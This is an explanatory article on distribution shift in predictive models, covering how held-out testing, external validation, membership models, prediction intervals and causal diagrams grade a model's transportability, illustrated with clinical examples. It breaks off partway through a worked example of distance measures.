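# Measuring and testing the severity of distribution shift before deploying a predictive model

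## What changes when a model is used beyond its training data?

A predictive model is a rule that turns what someone can measure now into an estimate of something not yet known. A hospital enters a patient's age, diagnoses and blood results and gets back a probability of readmission. Banks use such models to predict loan default, and chemists use them to predict whether a molecule will dissolve. The rule comes from past cases in which both the measurements (the inputs) and the result (the outcome, or label) were recorded. When people apply it to cases from another hospital, year or country, it often does worse.

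Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace the problem in medicine to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. Some twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic engine built from one site's data could work at others, because surveys showed that the frequency of diseases and the way they present varied so much from place to place.

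Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training distribution, $p(x,y)$, and its target distribution, $q(x,y)$, so that $p(x,y)\neq q(x,y)$. Here $x$ is the inputs and $y$ is the outcome. The training distribution is the population and process that produced the data used to fit the model, and the target distribution is the population and process on which people will use it. The process matters as much as the population, and includes the instruments, the coding rules and the habits of whoever decides which test to order. Other names for distribution shift include dataset shift and concept drift, and Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) note in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that the exact definitions vary too.

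### What a random held-out test measures

Developers usually check a new model by shuffling their records, fitting the model on perhaps 80% of them, and counting its errors on the rest. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its own data, which is a real danger in small samples. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, fitted models of death after injury to repeated samples from a trial of 20,207 patients and scored each model on the same data used to fit it. In the smallest samples, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score from the whole trial was 0.815.

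But the shuffle also guarantees that both piles of records come from the same hospitals and years, with the same laboratory and the same coding clerks. What the held-out pile estimates is the average loss $\ell$ of the model $h$ under the training distribution,

$$\epsilon_p(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(y,h(x))],$$

and the quantity a user wants is $\epsilon_q(h)$, the same average under $q$. A larger held-out set pins down the first more tightly and gives no information about the second. Nor do the more economical relatives of the random split, cross-validation and bootstrapping, which reuse all the records but still estimate performance in the population that supplied them. Collins and colleagues object even to calling the two halves of a split "independent", since they share a source.

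For example, a hypothetical hospital model uses a patient's record at discharge to predict whether the patient will have an unplanned readmission within a month. It is wrong for 8% of patients under 70 and for 18% of those aged 70 and over. One patient in five is in the older group, so a random held-out test gives an error of $0.8\times 8\% + 0.2\times 18\% = 10\%$. That figure is correct as long as one patient in five is 70 or over.

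External validation is the more demanding check. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines it as evaluating a model, exactly as first specified, on a different but relevant dataset that played no part in its development. Clinical researchers use it to test transportability, a model's ability to predict well in a population related to, but different from, the one its training data came from. A good result applies only to the population tested. Collins and colleagues consider the label "validated" arguably misleading because performance normally varies across places and periods, so no study can show that a model is valid everywhere.

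### How two distributions can differ

Any joint distribution factors into a mix of inputs and a relation between inputs and outcome, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Either factor can change.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome stays the same, so $p(x)\neq q(x)$ while $p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)$. Gruber and colleagues imagine a photographer who trains a classifier on pictures of animals in European cities, including some zoo elephants and giraffes, and then runs it on her safari pictures. Elephants look the same in both sets but appear at different rates. With unlimited training data this would do no harm, but real training sets contain few elephants, so the classifier may well be worse on them. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes the same mechanism in lending, where a sound credit model can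 deteriorate because applicants now come from a region of the inputs that the development data covered thinly. Lasko and colleagues point out that covariate shift can also improve performance at a new site, if an easily predicted subtype of the disease is more common there, and that a dishonest tester could use this to inflate a result.

Conditional shift is a change in how $y$ depends on $x$, so that $p(y\mid x)\neq q(y\mid x)$. Occupation coding is an example from outside medicine. Survey respondents describe their jobs in a few words, and experts assign each description a code. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which two experts from the same institute agreed on roughly 71% or 84% of codes, depending on the institute, while experts from different institutes agreed on 57%. The same description can get different codes depending on who codes it, so a model fitted to one institute's codes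 reflects that institute's unwritten rules.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes, $p(y)\neq q(y)$, while cases with a given outcome look as they did before, $p(x\mid y)=q(x\mid y)$. For example, a disease might become more common while patients who have it show the same symptoms as before. By Bayes' rule, this generally changes $p(y\mid x)$ as well, so label shift is also a conditional shift, but one that multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. If the share of patients with a disease rises from 10% to 20%, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A patient whose risk was 20% (odds of 0.25) now has a risk of 36% (odds of about 0.56).

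Most real shifts combine these categories. The popular taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out, reserves "concept shift" for cases where the relation between inputs and outcome changes but the mix of inputs does not (or where what each class looks like changes but the frequency of the outcome does not). It labels most combinations "other" shifts. "Conditional shift" is therefore a more useful name for any change in the relation, whether or not the mix of inputs also changes. It can also be impossible to tell which kind of shift has occurred. If more feverish patients arrive, the disease may have spread, or more feverish people may be coming in for some other reason. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell label shift from covariate shift from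 the data alone.

Overlap is the extent to which the inputs a model receives in use also occur in its training data. The density ratio $r(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ can express this, and Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, describe using it to reweight training cases to resemble the target population. Where $r(x)=3$, such inputs are three times as common in use as in training. Where $p(x)=0$ and $q(x)>0$, as with the zebras that will appear in the safari pictures but were absent from the training set, the ratio has no finite value and overlap has failed.

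The training distribution does not define a relation between inputs and outcome for the zebras, so asking whether that relation has changed makes no sense. Chen and Xia (2026) formalize this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Outside the region where training inputs occur, $p(y\mid x)$ can take any value without contradicting the training distribution. The usual measure of conditional shift, an average difference between the training and deployment relations, is therefore arbitrary there, and no sample can estimate it. To avoid this problem, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two relations only over inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions.

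### Two ways for a prediction to be good

Error rates are suitable for evaluating yes-or-no predictions. When a model gives probabilities, two further properties matter, and a shift can damage one without affecting the other.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called the AUC or AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case $i$ with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case $j$ without it, $P(\hat p(x_i)>\hat p(x_j)\mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0)$. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model is perfectly calibrated, a fraction $r$ of the cases it gives a risk of $r$ have the outcome, $P(Y=1\mid \hat p(X)=r)=r$.

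*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can rank patients well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had a c-statistic of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the c-statistic at 0.91, because the ranking would not change, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then have a predicted risk too low to justify advanced surgery. A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated at high risks. Riley and colleagues fitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to 2,188 patients from the western United States, then applied it to 38,642 others from the same trial. The predicted number of deaths was within about 1% of the actual number, but the model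 overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%.

Different kinds of shift can affect different aspects of a model's performance. Pure label shift leaves the c-statistic unchanged, because scores have the same distributions as before among patients with the condition and among those without it. It worsens calibration, however, because a patient whose risk is now 36% still gets a prediction of 20%. Covariate shift can lower the c-statistic even if every predicted probability is right, because patients are harder to rank at a hospital where they closely resemble one another. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had validated their model externally, and that where a comparison was possible the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. A fall of that size may come from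 a changed relation between predictors and outcome, a narrower mix of patients, or both.

### The same model at a second hospital

A second hospital, where half the patients are 70 or over, now adopts the readmission model. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the two hospitals' inputs differ only in the share of patients in each age group.

| | Error, under 70 | Error, 70 and over | Share 70 and over | Overall error |
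|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 8% | 18% | 20% | 10% |
| Second hospital, only the mix differs | 8% | 18% | 50% | 13% |
| Second hospital, mix and relation differ | 8% | 28% | 50% | 18% |

If the model errs as often as before within each age group, the overall error is $0.5\times 8\%+0.5\times 18\%=13\%$. The overall error rises only because more of the patients are older, and the model was already less accurate for older patients. Now suppose the second hospital sends many of its older patients to a nursing home that handles small crises itself. The same discharge record then no longer implies the same chance of return to hospital. If error in the older group rises to 28% as a result, the overall error is $0.5\times 8\%+0.5\times 28\%=18\%$.

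Of the 8-point rise in error from 10% to 18%, 3 points come from the changed mix of patients and 5 from the changed relation. This split assumes that the mix changes first and the relation second, the order Singh, Xia and colleagues use in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025). In the opposite order, the mix would account for 6 points and the relation for 2, because a higher error among older patients adds less to the average when there are fewer of them. The average also hides that the error rose by 10 points for older patients and not at all for younger ones. Singh and colleagues describe a readmission model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, a drop that seems too small to worry about but could hide serious harm to a subgroup.

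The second hospital can predict the 3-point difference before using the model. The training hospital already knows the error rate in each age group, so the second hospital can calculate the 13% by counting its older patients, without any outcome data of its own. The calculation requires overlap between the two hospitals' patients. If the training hospital had treated nobody over 70, there would be no 18% error rate to use for that group.

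No similar method works for the other 5 points, because the discharge records at the second hospital look the same whether the error among older patients is 18% or 28%. Only outcomes can distinguish the two, and each outcome takes a month to arrive. Following 200 older patients would then determine their error to within about six points either way. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical study of methods for detecting shift, notes that the error on the target cannot be computed directly without labels. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) offers a method for separating harmful shifts from benign ones, but it requires true labels, even if they come late. The 13% forecast is therefore valid only if the relation has held, which the inputs cannot confirm.

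Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who is employed. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The 9-point drop could come from a larger share of people whose employment was already hard to predict, a different relation between demographics and employment, or people of a kind rare in West Virginia. Each cause calls for a different fix, and formally dividing the drop among them requires some labelled cases from Maryland.

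### Three things called severity

People call a shift "severe" when they mean any of three things.

One is the size of the shift, which is how far $p$ and $q$ differ on a stated measure, regardless of the effect on any model. In the hospital example, the share of older patients differs by 30 percentage points. The severity of a test, meaning how far its data are from the training data, is also a measure of size, though how severe a test should be depends on the intended use.

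Another is performance loss, which is specific to one model and one pair of distributions. For the readmission model it is 8 points. A model with equal error in both age groups would have lost nothing from the change in age mix. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, give an unusually clear example of a larger shift without a larger loss. They ran a fixed tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals and measured how far each hospital's images were from those of a reference group of three other hospitals, in units of the ordinary variation within that group. On two of their measures, both hospitals were about 25 units away. On a third, the Mahalanobis distance, one was about 130 units away and the other about 270. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at the nearer hospital and rose slightly at the further one.

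The literature uses "severity" both for the distance between distributions and for the damage a shift does to the model. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) use both senses in *When to Trust a PFN*, where the word means distance in the main theorem and damage in the phrase "harm severity". *Failing Loudly* uses the second sense when it warns that, without further assumptions, a shift can degrade performance arbitrarily severely.

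The last is the harm done by the resulting errors, which depends on their type as well as their number. Suppose the second hospital discharges 1,000 patients and the model is wrong about 180 of them, an error rate of 18%. Some of those errors are needless follow-up calls, and others are patients who came back with no warning. If a missed return is as bad as nine needless calls, then 160 needless calls and 20 missed returns do as much harm as 340 needless calls, while 80 needless calls and 100 missed returns do as much harm as 980.

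Van Calster and colleagues derive the weight of nine for ovarian surgery. A surgeon who operates aggressively whenever the risk of malignancy reaches a threshold $t$ accepts up to $(1-t)/t$ needless operations for each cancer treated. The threshold often recommended for ADNEX is 10%, which gives nine. In researchers' discussions with clinicians from several countries, thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, giving weights from 19 to 1.5.

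## How can transportability be a matter of degree?

Passing validation on the following year's patients at the same hospital is weaker evidence that a readmission model transports than passing in ten countries. Whoever decides where to use a model needs a way to express that difference, but reports of external validation usually conclude only that the model transports or that it does not. Researchers have graded transportability by the kinds of change in setting under which a model still performs well, by how closely the test patients resemble the training patients, and by how much performance varies across many settings. Causal theorists use a stricter definition that does not allow for degrees.

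### Counting the kinds of difference crossed

Much of the medical vocabulary comes from Justice, Covinsky and Berlin's *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information* (1999). *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* reports that they distinguished transportability from reproducibility, which is accuracy for new patients from the same population. The populations in a test of transportability may differ in historical period, place, method of data collection, spectrum of disease or length of follow-up. Medical Algorithms, an online catalogue of clinical formulas, lists the levels of validation in Justice and colleagues' hierarchy.

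| Level | Type of validation | Where the test patients come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Internal | The development site, by splitting the data |
| 1 | Prospective | The development site again |
| 2 | Independent | A second site |
| 3 | Multi-site | Several sites |
| 4 | Multiple independent | Several sites and several groups |
| 5 | Multiple independent, with life tables | Several sites, groups and time intervals |

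The reasoning is inductive. A system that has proved accurate in more diverse settings is more likely to be accurate in an untested one, according to the summary in *Research Briefs*, published by AHRQ, the US government's health research agency. A level therefore reflects how much evidence has accumulated, not how hard the tests were. A second hospital counts as level 2 however far it is from the first.

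Later guidance often ranks the tests in such lists by difficulty. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* treats tests in a new period, a new place and a new clinical domain as increasingly strong, and *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide for cancer doctors, calls geographical validation more stringent than temporal. This is a fair rule of thumb, because a new hospital usually brings new scanners, laboratories and treatment habits, but it has clear exceptions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the prediction was 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7 within the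 same two countries. Conversely, a cirrhosis model in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) had a higher AUC among 28,670 US veterans, 96% of them men, than in the 115 centres that supplied its data (0.859 versus 0.815), although a higher AUC does not show whether the predicted risks were right.

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, compared the two kinds of crossing directly. Their measure was the calibration intercept, the constant $a$ that corrects a model's average prediction on the log-odds scale:

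$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1)=a+\operatorname{logit}\hat p(x).$$

Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high on average. A model of five-year mortality, fitted to 55,593 English patients diagnosed from 2004 to 2012, missed zero by 0.28 on patients diagnosed over the next two years. The researchers then refitted it without one region and tested it on later patients from that region, so that the test patients differed in both time and place. It missed by 0.46 in London and by 0.001 in the North East. The North East had only 235 patients, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.34, so its result cannot show that the model performs better when both time and place change than when only time does. The results suggest that two tests at the same level can differ a good deal.

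How well a model transports can also depend on the direction in which it is moved between settings. In *Prognosis and prognostic research*, Moons, Altman and colleagues (2009) describe a thrombosis model that lost accuracy when it was moved from hospital care to general practice. Another thrombosis model, built in general practice, ranked patients better when it was moved to hospital care.

### Measuring how alike the samples are

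In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (2015), Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues replace labels such as "another hospital" with a measurement. Their worked example is that second thrombosis model, which estimates the probability of a clot in a deep leg vein from seven patient characteristics and a D-dimer blood test. They fitted it to 1,295 general-practice patients and tested it on three other samples.

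Their procedure has three steps. The first measures how similar the development and validation samples are. The researcher pools the patients from both and fits a second logistic regression, the membership model, to predict which sample each patient came from, using the original model's predictors and the outcome. A c-statistic of 0.5 means the membership model cannot distinguish the samples on these variables, and 1 means it separates them completely. As a cross-check, the researcher compares the mean and standard deviation of the original model's predicted log odds in the two samples. A wider spread means the patients are more varied and therefore easier to rank by risk.

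Next, the researcher measures the model's c-statistic, calibration intercept and calibration slope in the new sample. The slope is the factor $b$ in $a+b\operatorname{logit}\hat p(x)$, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Finally, the researcher interprets these results according to how similar the new sample is to the development sample. Good performance shows reproducibility if the samples are similar and is evidence of transportability if they are not. The remedy for poor performance ranges from a new intercept to new coefficients, depending on what went wrong.

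| Sample | Care setting | With thrombosis | Membership c | Model's c | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Primary | 22% | – | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation 1 | Primary | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Validation 2 | Primary | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Validation 3 | Secondary | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

Without the membership column, these look like three external validations of roughly equal weight. The column shows that the 0.76 in the first sample is little more informative than an internal test result, while the 0.82 in the second is evidence about how the model performs in different patients. It also shows that, despite the labels, the second sample differed slightly more from the development data than the hospital sample did, even though both the second sample and the development data came from general practice.

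But the intercept was ten times as far from zero in the most similar sample as in the least similar one. Its value in the most similar sample, −0.52, means that the model overstated the odds of thrombosis by a factor of $e^{0.52}\approx1.7$. The patients' characteristics were nearly the same as in development, and only the frequency of thrombosis had changed, from 22% to 16%. The membership model includes the outcome, but a six-point difference in one yes-or-no variable can raise the c-statistic only to $0.5+0.06/2=0.53$ by itself. Membership c-statistics thus respond mainly to covariate shift, and a conditional shift that ruins calibration may hardly change them. They measure how demanding a test the new sample provides, and a model can perform well or badly at any level of difficulty.

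They also depend on which variables the membership model includes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers matched the cases with and without fractures on age, sex and other patient characteristics, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. After they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it was 0.52, close to chance. A membership model fitted only to patient characteristics would miss a change of scanner that could severely worsen such a classifier's performance. In small samples, it can also exaggerate the shift by overfitting chance differences. Riley and colleagues nevertheless recommend measuring relatedness, and other measures of distance can replace the membership model.

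The model's own c-statistic must be adjusted before it is used to judge transportability, because it also depends on how much the patients vary. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with a single predictor $x$ and log odds of $\beta x$. In the development population, $\beta$ was 3 and the standard deviation of $x$ was 1. In one new population, the predictor was weaker ($\beta=2$) but the patients varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The true log odds had the same spread in both populations, $3\times1=2\times1.5$, so the c-statistic stayed at 0.92 even though the model's predictions had become far too extreme. In another population, $\beta$ was still 3 but the standard deviation was 0.75, and the c-statistic fell to 0.88 although the model's predictions were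 still correct.

The model-based c-statistic distinguishes the two cases. The researcher takes the predicted risks of the validation patients, draws artificial outcomes at random with those probabilities, and computes the c-statistic on those outcomes. The result is the c-statistic the model would have in these patients if its predicted risks were correct. It was 0.96 where the predictor had weakened, so the model fell 0.04 short, and about 0.88 where the patients were only more alike. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for the patients' characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike.

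### One model, fourteen validations

Most models get one external validation or none. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the result of a single validation depends on which data are available. The model predicts whether a patient will be dead or badly disabled some months after a burst aneurysm causes bleeding around the brain (a subarachnoid haemorrhage). It uses age, the patient's clinical grade on admission, high blood pressure, the amount of blood on the scan, and the aneurysm's size and location. The data covered 11,931 patients in 14 clusters, each a trial, a set of related trials, or a hospital registry. The researchers left out one cluster at a time, fitted the model to the other 13, and tested it on the omitted cluster, treating each test as if it were the only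 external validation.

The calibration intercept pooled over the 14 tests was −0.06, which is close to perfect, but the individual intercepts ranged from −1.40 to 0.75. At −1.40, the model overstated the odds of a bad outcome about fourfold, so a patient with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of about 50%. The c-statistics averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

| Cluster | Patients | Membership c | Model's c | Intercept |
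|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHU | 60 | 0.93 | 0.75 | −1.40 |
| Tirilazad | 3,552 | 0.82 | 0.76 | −0.38 |
| IMASH | 327 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| SHOP | 1,500 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Utrecht | 433 | 0.74 | 0.76 | −1.03 |
| Leeds | 117 | 0.69 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| MASH1/2 | 1,484 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Small samples explain little of this variation. The $I^2$ statistic, which estimates the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than sampling error, was 97% for the intercept and 92% for the c-statistic. The extreme value of −1.40 comes from a trial of only 60 patients, but even the end of its confidence interval closest to zero is −0.71, and Utrecht, with 433 patients, had a value nearly as extreme.

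De Winkel and colleagues conclude that the model generally ranked patients well even in very different populations. The five clusters with membership c-statistics of 0.80 or more support this, since the model's c-statistics there were between 0.73 and 0.78. In the nine more similar clusters, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. The researchers call Leeds the one exception, because its patients resembled the others and the model still ranked them poorly. That interpretation is shaky because only 22 Leeds patients had a bad outcome, and the confidence interval for the c-statistic runs from 0.52 to 0.79. Leeds also hadn't recorded blood pressure history or the aneurysm's size or location, so the researchers imputed all three from the whole collection. Imputation would tend to make the Leeds patients look more like the others than they were, and to weaken the predictions for them.

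The model failed more clearly in IMASH, where it ranked patients little better than chance. Its calibration slope was 0.10, so large differences in predicted risk corresponded to almost no difference in outcome. De Winkel and colleagues attributed the low c-statistic to case mix, but the model-based c-statistic was 0.78, so the patients were varied enough for a correct model to rank them well. By Nieboer and colleagues' reasoning, the problem is in the relation between predictors and outcome, or in how the trial measured them.

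### The spread of performance over many settings

A pooled average of −0.06 gives a fifteenth hospital little idea of where its own result is likely to fall. Meta-analysts estimate that range with a prediction interval. Van Calster and colleagues give one for a model of death in hospital from Covid-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled c-statistic was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new cohort. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was much wider, from 0.23 to 1.89. The model ranks patients tolerably almost anywhere, but deaths at a new hospital could range from about a quarter to nearly twice the number predicted.

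The same kind of analysis can estimate the probability that a model will meet a stated standard in a new population. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* that a thrombosis model had a 0.03 probability of "good" performance, even after recalibration.

Conventional prediction intervals assume a shape, usually a normal curve, for the variation between settings. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, do without one. They call each setting a domain and define the transfer error as the average loss of a rule $f$, fitted to the data $S_T$ from a set $T$ of training domains, on the data $S_d$ from another domain $d$:

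$$e_{T,d}=\frac{1}{|S_d|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_d}\ell\big(f_{S_T}(x),y\big).$$

Some domains are harder to predict than others for any model, so they also divide this error by the error of the same kind of model fitted to domain $d$. A ratio of 2 means that the transferred model has twice the error of the model fitted to $d$.

To build the forecast interval, the analyst gathers data from $n$ domains and fixes the number $r$ of domains that will supply the training data. The next job is to fit the model to every possible set of $r$ domains and test it on each domain outside the set. The analyst pools all these errors and cuts off a fraction $1-\tau$ at each end. What remains covers the error in a new, unseen domain with a probability of at least

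$$(2\tau-1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

Training on each of 44 domains in turn and testing on each of the others gives $44\times43=1{,}892$ errors. Adding the unseen domain would bring the total to $45\times44=1{,}980$. If nothing distinguishes the unseen domain in advance, the error to be predicted is equally likely to be any of the 1,980. The range spanned by the middle 90% of the known errors ($\tau=0.95$) therefore contains it with a probability of at least $0.9\times1{,}892/1{,}980$, or 86%.

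The formula also limits the guarantee when there are few sites. With five domains, one of them used for training, the guarantee stays below $4/6$, or 67%, however wide the interval, and more patients per site would not raise that limit.

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of people who had stated what sure sum they would accept in place of a gamble. Within 38 of the groups, two machine-learning methods predicted these sums better than two economic theories of risk, though not by much. Across groups, the economic theories did better, and the upper ends of the machine-learning intervals were roughly twice as high as theirs. A further test suggests that the cause was not overfitting to the quirks of each group. In 30 national samples that had faced almost the same gambles, the intervals for the raw error were indistinguishable. When the researchers treated each gamble as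 its own domain, so that every test used an unfamiliar gamble, the gap was wider than before. Because the machine-learning models transferred well to new people but not to new gambles, transportability should be graded for a model and a particular kind of shift together.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new domain comes from the same pool of possible domains as the old ones. A steady trend over time breaks it, and so does selection of the test sites. This is a serious worry in medicine, where, as Riley and colleagues note, most external validations use whatever data are convenient. Andrews and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Suppose the new domain is of a kind at most $\Gamma$ times more or less common in its own pool than in the pool that supplied the data. The analyst then takes the worst-case ends of the interval, and $n+\Gamma^2$ replaces $n+1$ in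 the formula. With 44 domains and $\Gamma=3$, the guarantee falls from 86% to 73%, for a wider interval. Nothing in the 44 domains reveals the right value of $\Gamma$. (A different kind of grade, the largest shift a model can tolerate, turns this around and solves for the shift.)

### Why causal transportability is yes or no

In causal inference, transportability is a property of a relation, and researchers derive it from assumptions about what differs between settings. In *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim start from a causal diagram, where an arrow from age to readmission means that age helps determine readmission. A selection diagram adds a selection node, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the training and target settings. Leaving out the arrow from the selection node to a variable means assuming that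 the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings.

Suppose the two hospitals in the previous section's readmission example differ only in their mix of patients. The markers then point only at the inputs, which is covariate shift, and the relation $p(y\mid x)$ from the training hospital holds at the second one. If a nursing home near the second hospital also changes what happens to patients after discharge, a marker points at readmission too, and the training data no longer determine $p(y\mid x)$ at the second hospital.

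Formally, a relation transports if and only if it has the same value in the target setting under every causal model that fits both the diagram and the training data. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that a relation can fail to transport even under pure covariate shift, when a model works from a summary of the inputs. Suppose that, at every hospital, patients with only diabetes have a 10% risk of readmission and patients with only heart failure have a 30% risk, but the model receives just the number of chronic conditions. Patients with one condition then have an average risk of 20% where the two groups are equally large, and 28% where nine in ten of them have heart failure. The training data do not determine which value applies at another hospital, so the relation between the count and readmission does not transport, although the relation between the separate diagnoses and readmission does.

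Transportability has no degrees here because a marker has no size. The marker points at readmission whether the nursing home changes the risk by half a percentage point or by thirty. A relation that transports may still predict poorly, since it can hold exactly at a hospital whose patients are too alike to rank. When a relation doesn't transport, it may still be possible to put useful limits on the risk. In the example, the risk for patients with one condition must lie between 10% and 30% at any hospital. The width of that range is a matter of degree, but it measures how much remains unknown about the target.

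The verdict is also only as reliable as the diagram, because someone has to decide that no marker belongs on readmission. Beyond the statistical grades, the diagram gives a reason to expect, or not to expect, that a good record will continue. Fourteen successful validations in places without nursing homes would provide little evidence about a place with one.

### What to claim instead of "validated"

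Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever validated without qualification, for three reasons. First, patient populations vary, even between hospitals of the same type. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model ranked patients better at the cancer centres. Second, measurements vary. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, differences between the clinicians who asked about hormonal therapy accounted for about 20% of the variation in its recorded use, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted. Third, both populations and measurements change over time, as EuroSCORE's did. Sometimes the model itself causes the change, when doctors act on its predictions and prevent the events it predicted.

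They also reject common rules for declaring a model valid, such as a c-statistic above 0.7 or a new confidence interval that includes the old estimate. Neither rule has a scientific basis, and both ignore calibration, which tends to worsen more than discrimination when the place or period changes.

No model can ever meet Van Calster and colleagues' standard for being "validated", but their approach can still help a hospital choose one because they consider some evidence stronger than other evidence. They say that good results with little variation across tens of recent and diverse settings would be important and reassuring, though still no guarantee for the next hospital. They object to calling a model permanently "validated", and they recommend measuring the variation between settings, checking the model locally before use, and monitoring and updating it afterwards.

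A graded claim can include that information. For the haemorrhage model, it might read: in 14 trials and registries with patients from 1983 to 2012, the c-statistic ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 and the calibration intercept from −1.40 to 0.75; the ranking of patients by risk mostly held up in dissimilar populations, but the predicted risks need local recalibration. A hospital would then know to collect outcomes before trusting the predicted risks, and could compare its own patients with those in the 14 studies.

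A claim that a model transports should also name the model's use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes FIB-6, a score for liver disease that its developers derived from patients with chronic hepatitis C. Researchers later tested it on 2,472 patients with fatty liver disease in six countries. A low score still reliably ruled out advanced disease, but a high score was much less informative because many patients without advanced disease also had one. FIB-6 had therefore transported well enough to spare patients further tests, but not to justify an invasive procedure.

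## How is the size of a shift measured, and does it predict the performance loss?

A hospital can compare its patients' records with a model's training data before recording any outcomes, and express the difference as a distance. If larger distances reliably meant larger performance losses, the hospital could use this distance to predict how well the model will work. In several fields, distance and loss do tend to rise together, but only loosely. In a recent study of road traffic, the smallest of three shifts in one dataset caused the largest loss.

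### Five measures of distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases in one dataset to turn it into the other. For a single numerical feature,

$$W_1(p,q)=\int_0^1\left|F_p^{-1}(u)-F_q^{-1}(u)\right|du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the value that a fraction $u$ of the cases do not exceed. With two samples of equal size, the calculation amounts to sorting both and averaging the gaps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares shares of cases instead. It is the largest difference, at any cut-off $t$, between the fractions of the two datasets that lie at or below $t$:

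$$D(p,q)=\max_t\left|F_p(t)-F_q(t)\right|.$$

Suppose that five patients at each of the two hospitals in the readmission example stayed for the following numbers of days.

| | Shortest | | | | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second hospital | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

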